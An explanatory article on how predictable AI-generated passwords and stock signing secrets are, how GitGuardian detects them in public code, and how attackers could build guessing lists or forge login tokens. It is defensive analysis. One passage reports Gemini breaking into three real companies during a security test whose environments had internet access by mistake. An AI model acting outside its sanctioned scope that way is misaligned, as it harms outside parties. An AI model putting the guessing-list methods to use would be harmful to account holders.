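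Invicti attributes the habit to training data. Public code contains many examples with placeholder secrets, and a model trained on them will put a similar phrase in the same place. This is plausible and would explain why the phrases differ between companies with different training data, but Invicti didn't trace any of the phrases to particular examples.

Stock secrets are easier to guess than random-looking ones because they repeat exactly across unrelated apps. An attacker needs only a short list of phrases and doesn't have to estimate which characters a model prefers. Stock secrets are also easier to spot, since most programmers would recognise `supersecretkey` as a placeholder, whereas `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB` could pass for the output of a password manager.

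The study is limited as evidence about agents. Invicti generated the apps itself, so 5.7% is not the share of live websites with that secret. The count also includes apps where the string appears but doesn't protect anything. And the models returned each app as a set of files and couldn't run commands. They could have written code that creates a random secret when the app first starts, but unlike a coding agent, they couldn't call a secure random generator themselves.

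Invicti has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells tools that scan websites for flaws and has added checks for these secrets and logins to its scanner. But it published the full set of apps, so other researchers can repeat the count.

### Why a known signing secret is so dangerous

Many of the secrets in the study are for signing login tokens. When someone logs in to a web app, the app often sends the browser a login token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and may give their role, such as customer or administrator. The browser sends it back with every request. These tokens are different from the tokens that a language model chooses.

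The app adds a signature to each pass to stop people from altering it. It calculates the signature from the pass's contents and a secret that only the server should know. If someone changes "customer" to "administrator", the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the pass. But anyone who knows the secret can calculate a valid signature for any contents. Dan Murphy, who hosts Invicti's podcast, compares this to a teenager with access to a machine that prints driver's licences.

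Calin tried it on a restaurant-ordering app that GPT-5 had generated with the secret `supersecretjwt`. Starting from an ordinary customer account, he forged a pass with the administrator role and gained control of orders and menu items. The code that Invicti examined was otherwise fairly careful. It checked its input, protected the database against malicious commands and allowed only administrators to make changes. The last protection failed because the app couldn't tell a forged administrator pass from a real one.

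A forged pass skips the login page, so neither a strong administrator password nor a limit on login attempts helps. Anyone with an ordinary account has a validly signed pass and can test possible secrets against it on their own computer, as an attacker would with a stolen password file. The usual signing method is fast, unlike bcrypt. With a good guessing list, one graphics card could find an AI-made secret with 27 bits of entropy in well under a second, so replacing `supersecretkey` with a random-looking string from a model may not be enough.

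### Tests of newer agents

No published test appears to have repeated Irregular's password prompts on agents released since. The closest is Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (August 2026). Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, asked Claude Code (with Sonnet 5), Cursor (with Composer 2.5) and Codex (with GPT 5.5) to build a website where users log in and share documents. Each agent built the site twice, once in its default mode and once in plan mode, where it proposes a plan before writing any code.

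In one of the six builds, Composer 2.5 in plan mode wrote code that fell back to the signing secret `dev-secret-change-me` if nobody had set one, with no check when the app started. Datadog rated this the most serious flaw in the experiment because it would let an outsider pose as an administrator. Planning first therefore didn't reliably protect against insecure defaults, although Sonnet 5, also in plan mode, wrote code that checked its settings strictly instead of relying on them.

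The test had only one build for each combination, which is too few to estimate a rate for any agent. Datadog also relied on an AI reviewer, Sonnet 5, which usually reported only eight findings per build and could have left out weaker credentials elsewhere. The test does show that a newer agent can still write a fallback secret into an app with real login functions.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the same problem in a released product. Early versions of PraisonAI Platform, software for running teams of AI agents, also fell back to `dev-secret-change-me`. The developers had included a safety check, but it ran only if the operator had changed a separate setting from its default, "dev". Anyone who knew the phrase could log in as any existing user of an affected installation, including administrators. The flaw has a severity score of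 9.8 out of 10, and version 0.1.4 fixes it. The case shows that such placeholders can remain in software that people install, but GCVE doesn't identify who or what wrote the line, so it isn't evidence of an AI-made secret.

More specific instructions may lead to better results. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 a similar job in April 2026. Datadog's prompt asked for signed login tokens but gave no instructions about the signing secret. Ong and Vikati's prompts told the agents to keep the secret in an environment variable and to make the app stop immediately if the variable was missing. Automated scanners found no hardcoded secrets across 12 sessions, but none of the 12 apps limited repeated login attempts, which the prompts hadn't mentioned. The two tests also used different models and checking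 tools, so the comparison can't show that the instructions alone made the difference.

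## How common are AI-made passwords in public code?

AI-made passwords seem to be rare in public code. GitGuardian checked 34 million passwords posted on GitHub over five months and classified about 28,000, or 0.08%, as generated by language models. The true number could be higher or lower, because GitGuardian doesn't say how often its method flags ordinary passwords by mistake or misses AI-made ones. Many more credentials of every kind leak on GitHub each year, but that is a separate problem that affects random passwords too.

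### The first searches

The earliest evidence came from GitHub searches for character sequences common in AI-generated passwords. Manthorpe reported 113 results for `K9#mP`, a common opening in Claude's passwords, and 14 for `k9#vL`, which often appears in Gemini's. Irregular describes similar searches that returned dozens of results.

Coincidence can't explain this many matches. A random 16-character password drawn from 70 characters has about a 1 in 140 million chance of containing a given five-character string. But Manthorpe writes that most of the results were innocent, such as security guides, code for testing password strength and placeholders. Irregular suspected that some belonged to real servers or services, but neither account gives a number.

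Searches like these also miss most AI-made passwords. The string `k9#vL` occurs in only two of the 50 Gemini 3 Flash passwords that Irregular published, and `K9#mP` occurs in none of the 50 from Claude Opus 4.6. These strings don't reliably identify the model either. Two of the Gemini passwords begin with `k9#mP`, so a search for `K9#mP` that ignored capitals would count them as Claude's.

### What 40 models have in common

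GitGuardian wanted a way to recognise AI-made passwords without relying on one fixed sequence of characters. Gaetan Ferry, a researcher interviewed about the work by the news site SecuritySenses, started with the 200 passwords that the company had collected from each of 40 models.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35% for uniqueness, well below the 60% in Irregular's smaller sample. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the share of repeats rises as a sample grows. The open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma scored between 50% and 60%.

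Most models followed a similar template even when the whole password was new. They cycled through a capital letter, a digit, a symbol and a lowercase letter, with slight variations. Every password from Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with a capital letter, as did at least 99% of those from the Llama models. Many models also reused longer fragments.

| Model | Fragment | Share of the model's passwords containing it |
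| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | `7!` | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | `vQ7!mZ` | 6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | `x7#pL9` | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | `8d` | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | `Gx#8dL` | 96% |

Models from different companies produced some of the same fragments. `L2` appeared in passwords from 10 of the 11 providers, and `#kL9` appeared in those from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. GitGuardian doesn't explain the overlap. Similar training data is one possible cause.

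GitGuardian also calculates how much more common each fragment is than it would be by chance, but its multipliers are too high. It says `vQ7!mZ` was 41 billion times as common in GPT-5.2's passwords as in random ones. That figure compares how often the fragment appears anywhere in a password with the chance of finding it at one fixed position. A six-character fragment can start at 15 places in a 20-character password, so a fairer figure is about 3 billion. The multiplier for `#kL9`, 954 million, matches a calculation for five characters instead of four, which makes it another 94 times too high. Even after correction, the fragments are far too common to have appeared by chance.

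### Recognising a password with a Markov chain

GitGuardian used Markov chains to build a detector from these patterns. A Markov chain treats a password as a sequence of characters in which the probability of each character depends only on the one before it. To build a chain, a program counts how often one character follows another in a set of example passwords.

Suppose the examples are `PASS`, `P@SS` and `PA$$`, three of the strings in GitGuardian's own illustration. All of them begin with `P`. The next character is `A` in two cases and `@` in one, so the chain gives `A` a probability of 2/3 and `@` a probability of 1/3. After `A`, the characters `S` and `$` are equally likely. After an `S`, the chance of another `S` is 1/2, and so is the chance that the password ends. The probability of the whole string `PASS` is the product of its steps:

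1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

The chain also gives a probability of 1/6 to `PAS`, which wasn't among the examples, so it can be used to detect new passwords in the same style. A string that starts with `X` gets a probability of zero, although practical programs usually give a small probability to pairs missing from the examples.

The signal is strong in Irregular's list of real AI-made passwords. The digit `7` appears in 48 of the 50 Claude strings, followed by `$` in 31, `#` in 15 and a letter in two. A chain built from this list would give `$` a 65% chance after `7`, whereas a random generator with 70 characters would choose it 1.4% of the time. Many such differences multiply together over a whole password.

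GitGuardian built one chain for each selected model, one for each provider or model family, and a general chain from the whole collection. It then tested them on a second set of AI-made passwords. The chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. Picking one of 40 models at random would be right 2.5% of the time, so the patterns help identify where a password came from. But wrong answers were common, often because similar models and providers share patterns.

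That test contained only AI-made passwords, so it doesn't show how well the chains distinguish them from other passwords. GitGuardian reports only an average for that comparison. The general chain's average surprise score was about half as high for AI-made passwords as for random or ordinary ones, meaning that it rated the AI-made ones as more likely. An average can hide a large overlap between the groups' scores, and even a small overlap can produce many wrong matches in a search through millions of passwords.

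### The three conditions for a match

GitGuardian set three conditions for classifying a password as AI-made:

- The chain for one model identified it with more than 75% confidence.
- The chain for one provider also identified it with more than 75% confidence.
- The general chain gave it a perplexity below 100.

GitGuardian doesn't state outright that a password had to meet all three, but it calls the approach conservative, which suggests that it did.

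Perplexity measures how poorly a chain predicts a string. By the usual definition, a perplexity of 10 means that each character was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely ones. A limit of 100 is then less strict than it sounds. A keyboard has 94 printable characters apart from the space, so a chain that treated them all as equally likely would give every password a perplexity of 94, which is under the limit. GitGuardian's general chain doesn't treat characters as equally likely and would score many random strings well above 94, but the company doesn't say how many would stay within the limit.

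The meaning of "confidence" is also unclear. If it compares the chains with each other, a score above 75% means only that a password looks much more like one provider's output than another's. A person or a password manager could still have made it, and only the perplexity limit would separate AI-made passwords from the rest.

GitGuardian left out xAI's models because they often wrote passwords such as `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, and a chain built from those would also match weak passwords that people invent. The scan therefore can't measure how common this style of AI-made password is, and it probably misses stock secrets such as `supersecretkey` for the same reason.

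### What the scan found

GitGuardian applied the conditions to 34 million passwords that its monitoring system had detected on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. The table shows how it attributed the matches.

| Provider | Passwords flagged | Share of all flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
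| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta (Llama) | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

The Anthropic matches had the highest average confidence, 92%, but the ranking is a weak guide to which models people use for passwords. More than a third of the provider attributions were wrong in GitGuardian's own test. The 75% threshold should reduce the errors, but GitGuardian doesn't say by how much. A provider whose models follow a rigid pattern is also easier to detect than one whose output varies.

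Most of the flagged passwords were in JSON files, which store structured data. These files can hold live settings or test data, and GitGuardian doesn't separate the two. About 1,800 matches were more worrying because they involved `.env` files, where developers keep an app's environment variables. Each of these files contained at least one flagged credential, such as an encryption key or a password for an outside service.

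Other flagged passwords were in connection strings, which give a program the address and login details of a database or web service. GitGuardian takes these as a sign that people ask chatbots for passwords, unless a coding agent configured the service. That exception is large because coding agents routinely set up databases.

GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread. In *The Bot Left a Fingerprint*, a shorter version of the study for developers, McDaniel also describes AI-made passwords as a small part of all leaked passwords.

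### How many of the 28,000 are real?

GitGuardian does not report what share of ordinary passwords the combined conditions would wrongly flag (the false-positive rate). A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 34,000 false matches among the 34 million passwords checked. That is more than the 28,000 matches the scan found in total, so the real rate must be lower. At 1 in 2,000, about 17,000 of the matches would be false, and at 1 in 10,000, about 3,400 would be.

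One way to measure the error rate would be to run the same chains on passwords published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since nearly every match would be false. GitGuardian has GitHub data going back to 2021, but its account of the study doesn't mention such a test.

Claude Code can label a commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project, with a line naming Claude as co-author. Only 41 of the 8,700 commits with a password attributed to Anthropic (0.5%) had this line, which is another reason for caution. GitGuardian explains that the line is optional and that Claude adds it only when it makes the commit itself, so many commits with Claude's code don't have it.

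Missing co-author lines probably don't explain the whole gap. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, its annual report on leaked credentials, counted 2.16 million commits with Claude's co-author line in December 2025. If those were only 0.5% of the commits containing Claude Code's work, the total would be more than 400 million, but all of public GitHub averaged about 160 million commits a month that year.

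Many of the 8,700 commits therefore probably had other origins, unless commits with passwords are much less likely than others to have the line. Some developers may have pasted a password from a chat or used Claude through another coding tool. Others may have written or generated the password without AI, so the match would be false. The 41 marked commits are the best evidence that agents put such passwords into public code, but they are too few to show how often.

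The matches held steady at about 1,500 a week. Commits with Claude's co-author line, meanwhile, grew from 22 in January 2025 to millions a month by the end of the year. If coding agents were the main source of the flagged passwords, one might expect the weekly count to rise too. A constant rate of false matches would produce a steady count, but so would growing use of agents that were getting better at calling secure generators.

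The 28,000 figure could also be too low. The chains had only 200 examples from each model, and a different prompt or interface can change which strings a model produces most often. The 75% thresholds may exclude passwords whose patterns several providers share. GitGuardian doesn't report what share of known AI-made passwords met all its conditions, so there is no reliable way to correct for the ones it missed.

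### Leaked credentials of every kind

In its annual report, GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The total includes passwords, API keys and private keys, regardless of who or what created them.

This total is lower than the 34 million passwords in the five-month scan, so the two counts must follow different rules. The annual report filters out many strings that only look like credentials, whereas the scan may have included placeholders or repeated passwords. At the 2025 rate, five months would add about 12 million new credentials, and 28,000 would be 0.2% of them. By either count, AI-made passwords are a small part of the total, provided that the scan didn't miss a very large number of them.

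Leak totals also depend on the detector. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, cites GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23.8 million for 2024. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* gives about 21 million for the same year. GitGuardian had improved its false-positive filter and recounted earlier years, which appears to have removed about a tenth of the 2024 total. The paper calls the earlier figure "a vendor measurement, not a census" and adds that detecting a credential doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it. The same caution applies to the 28,000 AI-made passwords.

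For AI-assisted code, the GitGuardian report looks most closely at Claude Code. It puts the leak rate at 3.2% for commits with Claude's co-author line, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September but doesn't establish the cause.

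Those yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. A rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, and a year's average can't be higher than the rate in its worst month. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits were made in December, so the monthly figures imply an average of 26 per 1,000 at most. GitGuardian may have counted leaks differently in the two calculations. So the claim that Claude Code leaked twice as often is less certain than the headlines suggest, although both sets of figures show a higher rate in the middle of the year.

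The size of the commits explains part of the difference. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as other commits, but the gap had closed by the end of the year. The leak rates per line of code may have been much closer. None of these figures shows who chose the leaked credentials. For example, a developer may have given Claude a real API key, which Claude then wrote into a file.

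### Predictable and leaked are different faults

*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Apiiro that found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. The credentials had leaked through the approvals that Claude Code saves when a user tells it not to ask again about a command. A secure random generator would not have helped, because a leak exposes a strong password as completely as a weak one.

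Published credentials can also stay usable for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public repositories, based on a snapshot that closed in August 2025. In July 2026, the company tested the credentials it had found. Of these, 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than two years. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), sponsored by GitGuardian, warns that attackers' AI agents are now exploiting such leaks. Truffle Security and GitGuardian both sell tools for finding leaked credentials.

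GitHub automatically blocks some leaks, but by default it catches only formats that it recognises, such as particular companies' keys. Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the working credentials had other formats, including the connection strings that often contain database passwords. AI-made passwords have no standard format, so this block probably stopped few of them before GitGuardian's scan. In October 2026, after the scan, GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced a detector that also considers the surrounding context.

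A password's predictability matters when an attacker can't read it and has to guess, as with a live server whose code is private. Scans of public code don't cover those cases. GitGuardian's annual report found at least one hardcoded credential in 32.2% of the internal company repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The report doesn't give the number that were AI-made, so the 0.08% figure from public code can't be applied to private code.

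Personal accounts are even harder to study this way, and these scans can't show how many people use AI-made passwords for them. If someone asks a chatbot for an email password and types it into a sign-up page, the password never reaches GitHub.

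## Could attackers build guessing lists from chatbot outputs?

Yes, and it would take little skill. An attacker can ask a chatbot for a password many times, count the answers and try the most common ones first. Irregular's data suggest that a list of the 30 different passwords in its Claude sample would include about 48% of the passwords the same model gives for the same prompt. A similar list for GPT-5.2 would include only about 4%. Such a list works only on accounts whose passwords came from a chatbot or agent, and it may fail completely if the attacker has the wrong model or prompt. Attackers already use lists of weak passwords and factory defaults, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public report of a confirmed break-in through a random-looking AI-made password.

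### Copying the answers or learning the style

Irregular compares the idea to the dictionary attack. Decades ago, attackers began guessing English words and common patterns first instead of trying every combination of characters in order. They could also try AI-generated passwords early, but Irregular describes this as a possibility that depends on someone developing tools to list such passwords efficiently.

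The simplest guessing list contains passwords exactly as the chatbot generated them. An attacker collects them from many separate conversations and sorts them by how often each appears. The list can only match a password that the model has already given the attacker.

An attacker can also use a statistical model to guess passwords they have never seen. The Markov chains that GitGuardian used to detect AI-made passwords can generate new strings in the same style. GitGuardian points out that common password-cracking programs already support this method.

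Irregular's main list includes the Claude password `k7#Tm9$vLp2&xQ8!`, and a later run produced `k7#Tm9$vLp2&xQ!8`, with the last two characters swapped. A list of exact strings containing only the first would miss the second, but a model of Claude's style might generate both.

Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) measured this advantage for passwords that people choose. In *PassGPT+*, they further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 9.5 million passwords from a large leak. They then tested it on 2.4 million passwords from the same leak, none of which were in the training set. A list of the training passwords would therefore have matched none of them, but the model matched 22.53% with 100 million guesses.

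With a million guesses, the model matched only 0.78% of the test passwords, so a model like this is mainly useful against a stolen password file, where guessing is fast. These figures don't apply to AI-made passwords, because the test covered human passwords of at most 10 characters. AI-made passwords are usually longer but much more alike.

No published test appears to measure how many AI-made passwords a statistical model could guess. GitGuardian says its Markov chains would be far more efficient than trying every combination, but its demonstration shows only three strings in the style of Claude Opus 4.6. All three are 23 characters long and contain `&` twice, whereas Irregular's Claude passwords are shorter and never repeat a character. A simple Markov chain has no record of which characters it has already used. If the passwords in GitGuardian's sample also avoid repeats, many of the chain's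 guesses would be strings that Claude rarely writes.

Anyone can run an open model such as Llama on their own computer and read the probability it gives to every possible next token, so an attacker may not need to estimate these probabilities from samples. Outsiders can't get the full set of probabilities for GPT-5.2 or Claude.

### How much would a list cover?

A sample of 50 passwords can't include everything a model might write. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next output will be a password that hasn't appeared before, by dividing the number of passwords that appeared exactly once by the total number of outputs.

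To see why this works, suppose an attacker has collected all but the last of Claude's 50 passwords. The last one will be new to the attacker only if it is one of the 26 strings that appear exactly once in the full sample. Any of the 50 could have come last, so the chance of a new string is about 26/50, or 52%. The remaining 48% is the list's estimated coverage.

Because the sample is so small, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 65%. Claude's most frequent string accounts for about 36 of the 48 percentage points, and the other 29 strings together add only about 12.

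In a separate run, Irregular generated 10 passwords at a temperature of 1.0, the highest that Claude allows. Four of the 10 are among the original 50, including two copies of the most frequent string. That fits the estimate, although 10 passwords are too few to test it closely and the higher temperature should make the output slightly more varied. At a temperature of 0, Claude produced its most frequent string all 10 times, so a one-entry list would have covered every answer.

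A list of exact strings is much less useful for the other two models. In the GPT-5.2 sample, one string appeared twice and 48 appeared once, so about 96% of new passwords would be missing from the list. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a string, so the list's estimated coverage is zero, though the true figure is probably a little higher.

The same calculation works for parts of passwords. The table uses Irregular's three lists to compare coverage of whole passwords with coverage of their first eight characters.

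| Model | Strings seen once, out of 50 | New passwords already on the list | New passwords whose first eight characters are on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 48% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | About 0% | 42% |

About half of GPT-5.2's new passwords would start with a familiar sequence, but hardly any would match in full. A statistical model could exploit this by combining common openings with likely endings. But guessing the opening correctly doesn't help an attacker by itself, because an attacker can test only complete passwords against a login page or a stolen hash. For every GPT-5.2 password on Irregular's list, the attacker would still have to guess at least eight more characters.

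Larger samples make better lists. GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that 35% were unique. "Unique" could mean different strings or strings that appeared only once, but either way, no more than 35% of the sample appeared only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a list made from that sample would cover at least 65% of new passwords from the same set-up. The larger sample may not fully explain the higher figure, since the two companies' set-ups evidently differed.

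### What else does the attacker have to know?

These percentages all assume that the victim's password came from the same model, prompt and settings as the attacker's list. A different set-up can make most of the list useless. For example, 30 of Irregular's 50 Claude passwords begin with a capital letter, so they could not match any in GitGuardian's Claude Opus sample, where every password begins with a lowercase letter. An attacker could combine lists for many models and prompts, but would then need more guesses for each account.

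Irregular suggests that an attacker could narrow the search by working out which model wrote a service's code. A recognisable password in a public file could be one clue. The attacker still wouldn't know the exact prompt, and a coding agent usually writes a password in the middle of a longer task. The database password in Irregular's Docker example, `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`, has no symbols, but all 150 passwords in its three chatbot lists have them, so a list built from simple chat requests would have missed it. No published study appears to measure how often agents' passwords match those from a direct request.

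At a login page, the attacker also needs a valid username. Many databases have a main account with a standard name such as `root`, so the username is easy to guess. For a personal account, the username is often an email address, which may have appeared in an earlier leak. Stolen password files commonly list usernames or email addresses next to the hashes.

Attackers have the most trouble finding out whether the owner used a chatbot, because they can't see the password before guessing it.

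### One guess on many accounts

An attacker doesn't have to know who used a chatbot if the same guess can be tried on everyone. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts has a password that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in reply to Irregular's prompt. A service with a million accounts would then have 100 such passwords. Trying Claude's most frequent string once on every account would open about 36 of them:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.36 = 36

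The plausible range is 24 to 50, because it's uncertain how often Claude produces that string. Limiting failed attempts per account wouldn't prevent this, although a service might notice a million login attempts with the same password or many attempts from a few IP addresses.

The weak point of the calculation is the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000. GitGuardian's figure for public code is 8 in 10,000, but that figure covers many models and all kinds of prompts. If only a tenth of the 100 passwords came from the right model and prompt, the attacker would open about four accounts.

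Strings further down the list would open far fewer accounts. Trying all 30 strings from the Claude sample would take almost 30 million attempts and open about 48 accounts, 36 of them in the first million attempts. With GPT-5.2, the first million would probably open no more than two or three, because GitGuardian's test suggests that no single string makes up more than about 2.4% of the model's answers.

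### Random-looking strings that attackers already try

Attackers have used this method with factory passwords for years. *The Top 10 Not So Common SSH Usernames and Passwords* (Ullrich, 2024) describes strings that often appear in attempts to log in to servers remotely. One of them, `345gs5662d34`, looks random but is the default password for a model of Polycom desk phone. Another is the default for some routers.

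Attackers were still trying the phone password in 2026. The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record what attackers type, and its *A password is a fingerprint* covers about 12.2 million login attempts between 21 June and 3 August. Attackers at 305 internet addresses tried `345gs5662d34` as both username and password. OffSeq suspects that most of them no longer know why the string is on their lists.

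OffSeq also found that attackers use separate lists for different targets. In one 48-hour period, 2,114 addresses tried passwords on only one type of service and 11 tried more than one. Many of the lists consisted of default passwords for particular cameras, routers or modems. A list aimed at databases that AI agents had set up would follow the same approach.

Factory passwords are a much better target, however. A manufacturer may give the same password to every device of one model, so a single guess opens any device whose owner hasn't changed it. By contrast, Claude's most common password in one experiment made up about a third of its answers there but never appeared in another. OffSeq doesn't mention any AI-made passwords in its data, but it published only the most common entries, so rarer ones could have gone unreported.

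### The GoBruteforcer botnet

Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer*, published in January 2026, a month before Irregular's study, provides the closest link between AI-written configurations and real password-guessing attacks. It describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that attackers control remotely. GoBruteforcer takes over Linux servers and uses them to guess passwords for databases, file-transfer services and database administration pages on other servers.

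The attackers' control server sends each infected machine a list of 200 credentials to try. The passwords come from a pool that typically contains 375 to 600 common weak ones, sometimes with variations based on the username, such as `appuser1234`. The operators change the usernames and targets several times a week. Some lists focus on cryptocurrency projects, and Check Point found tools for emptying crypto wallets on one infected server. Payments to the operators' wallets showed that at least some of these attacks had made money.

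Check Point attributes the current wave of attacks to the reuse of AI-generated server examples and to older web-server packages with weak default settings. To test the AI connection, its researchers asked two widely used language models for help setting up a MySQL database in Docker. Both wrote almost identical configurations with stock usernames of the kind the botnet tries, such as `appuser` and `myuser`.

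This helps attackers, who then only need to guess the password. But there is little evidence that AI is driving the attacks. Check Point notes that most of these names have appeared in tutorials and documentation for years, which is probably where the models learned them. It tested only two models and doesn't report how many of the attacked servers had AI-written configurations. It doesn't believe GoBruteforcer specifically targets AI-assisted installations, although it thinks widespread use of language models may help the botnet succeed. SecurityWeek's *GoBruteforcer Botnet Targeting Crypto, Blockchain Projects* quotes that caveat but says in its introduction that AI-generated deployments are fuelling the botnet's spread.

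Check Point's estimate that more than 50,000 servers may be vulnerable also calls for caution, because it is extrapolated from leaked passwords. Check Point compared the botnet's credential list with about 10 million leaked passwords and found an overlap of roughly 2.44%. It then applied that percentage to the 2.23 million MySQL servers and 560,000 PostgreSQL servers reachable over the internet, which gave about 54,600 MySQL servers and 13,700 PostgreSQL servers.

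The calculation assumes that database passwords are as weak as those in the leaks. It also doesn't account for whether the botnet has the right username or whether the server accepts logins from unknown addresses. Check Point calls the result a rough upper limit, so "up to 68,000" would describe it better than "more than 50,000". The estimate covers exposed databases in general, not just those that AI helped set up.

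GoBruteforcer tries common, weak passwords, so a random-looking AI-made password would probably withstand its current lists, though a stock phrase such as `password` would not. The 30 different strings in Irregular's Claude sample would fit in a list of 200 passwords, but Check Point doesn't report seeing any like them.

### Has anyone broken in this way?

No one appears to have publicly reported a confirmed break-in through a random-looking AI-generated password. Irregular and GitGuardian found such passwords in public files and warned that attackers could guess them, but neither described a case where an attacker had. Gizmodo went beyond this evidence when it wrote that there are apps and services "just waiting to be cracked".

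The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A login with a correctly guessed password looks much like any other login in a service's records. Even if investigators recovered the password, they might assume that a password manager generated it.

In the nearest case, an AI system did the guessing. In September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered protected systems at three real companies during a security test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Irregular ran the test. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake.

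In one run, Gemini tried passwords repeatedly until it got in. In the other two, it used login details it had found in public code. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026) attributes the break-ins to guessing without making this distinction. Neither account describes the password Gemini guessed, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone has exploited an AI-generated password.

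Attackers may also have little reason to try AI-made passwords while much simpler guesses still work. Bonnett (2026), in *The Danish National Registry Could Use A Lesson In How To Create*, reports a hacker's claim to have entered Denmark's national registry with `123456`, one of the best-known weak passwords.

One official-looking source does treat the February findings as a case of actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of news about AI incidents. Its entry on the findings, *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn*, has the label "AI Incident", used when an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm. The monitor's other main label, "AI Hazard", is for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

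An AI system wrote the explanation for the label, and the page carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. According to the explanation, harm is "realized or at least ongoing" because people may be using such passwords now. It contains no example of a victim or a break-in, so "AI Hazard" would fit the evidence better.

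## What should people do about their own passwords?

People with AI-made passwords should replace them with random ones from a password manager, starting with their email account. They should also add a passkey or two-factor authentication wherever a service offers it. Most experts quoted in the press gave similar advice, and it agrees with current official guidance. The popular tip to pick a long, memorable phrase is less reliable, because it works well only if the words are chosen randomly, using dice or software.

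### What the experts advised

Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav told Sky News that anyone with an AI-made password should change it immediately. Graeme Stewart, head of public sector at the security company Check Point, was calmer, calling the problem "avoidable, high-impact when it goes wrong" and saying it had a simple fix. Robert Hann, a vice-president at Entrust, recommended passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key held on the user's device. For accounts without passkeys, the Sky News article gives advice it calls universal, which is to pick a long, memorable phrase and not ask an AI for one.

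Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told ITPro that employers should ban public chatbots for security-sensitive tasks and require approved password managers. He also wanted staff training to encourage passkeys and multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Malwarebytes prefers passkeys too, and suggests that people with AI-made passwords change them and turn on two-factor authentication, also called two-step verification.

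All of these advisers except Curran work for companies that sell security. Check Point and Malwarebytes sell protective software, Entrust sells login and identity products, and Irregular's business is AI security. But their advice largely matches that of two government bodies, NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and people can follow it without paying for anything.

Lahav and Stewart differ mainly on how urgently people should change AI-generated passwords. Stewart's less urgent view fits the evidence better, since nobody appears to have reported a confirmed break-in through a random-looking AI-made password. But changing a password takes only a few minutes, so it makes sense to follow Lahav's advice at once for the most important accounts.

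Replacing a password once because it came from a predictable source is different from changing it routinely, especially if software generates the new one. The advice against changing passwords is about routine changes, which lead people to recycle old ones. In *How to create secure passwords*, a guide from the consumer group Which?, Turner reports that the NCSC advises against changing a password unless someone has stolen it. NIST likewise forbids services to require regular changes, although they must force one if there is evidence of compromise.

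The measures protect against different attacks, as the table shows.

| Protection on the account | Someone guesses the password | Another site leaks the user's password | A fake login page collects what the user types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made password, used on one account | Not protected | Usually protected | Not protected |
| Random password, used on one account | Protected | Protected | Not protected, though a password manager may expose the fake |
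| AI-made password plus a code from a phone | Mostly protected | Mostly protected | Not protected if the attacker uses the code at once |
| Passkey, with an AI-made password still active | Not protected | Usually protected | Protected only if the user never types the password |
| Passkey, with password login switched off | Protected | Protected | Protected |

### Password managers

A password manager keeps passwords in an encrypted vault, fills them in on websites and creates new ones with a secure random generator. Using the generator avoids the weakness that Irregular found, but only for the passwords it creates. Saving `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` in a vault doesn't make it harder to guess. Online strength tools rate AI-made passwords highly, so testing passwords with one, as Turner suggests, won't help here.

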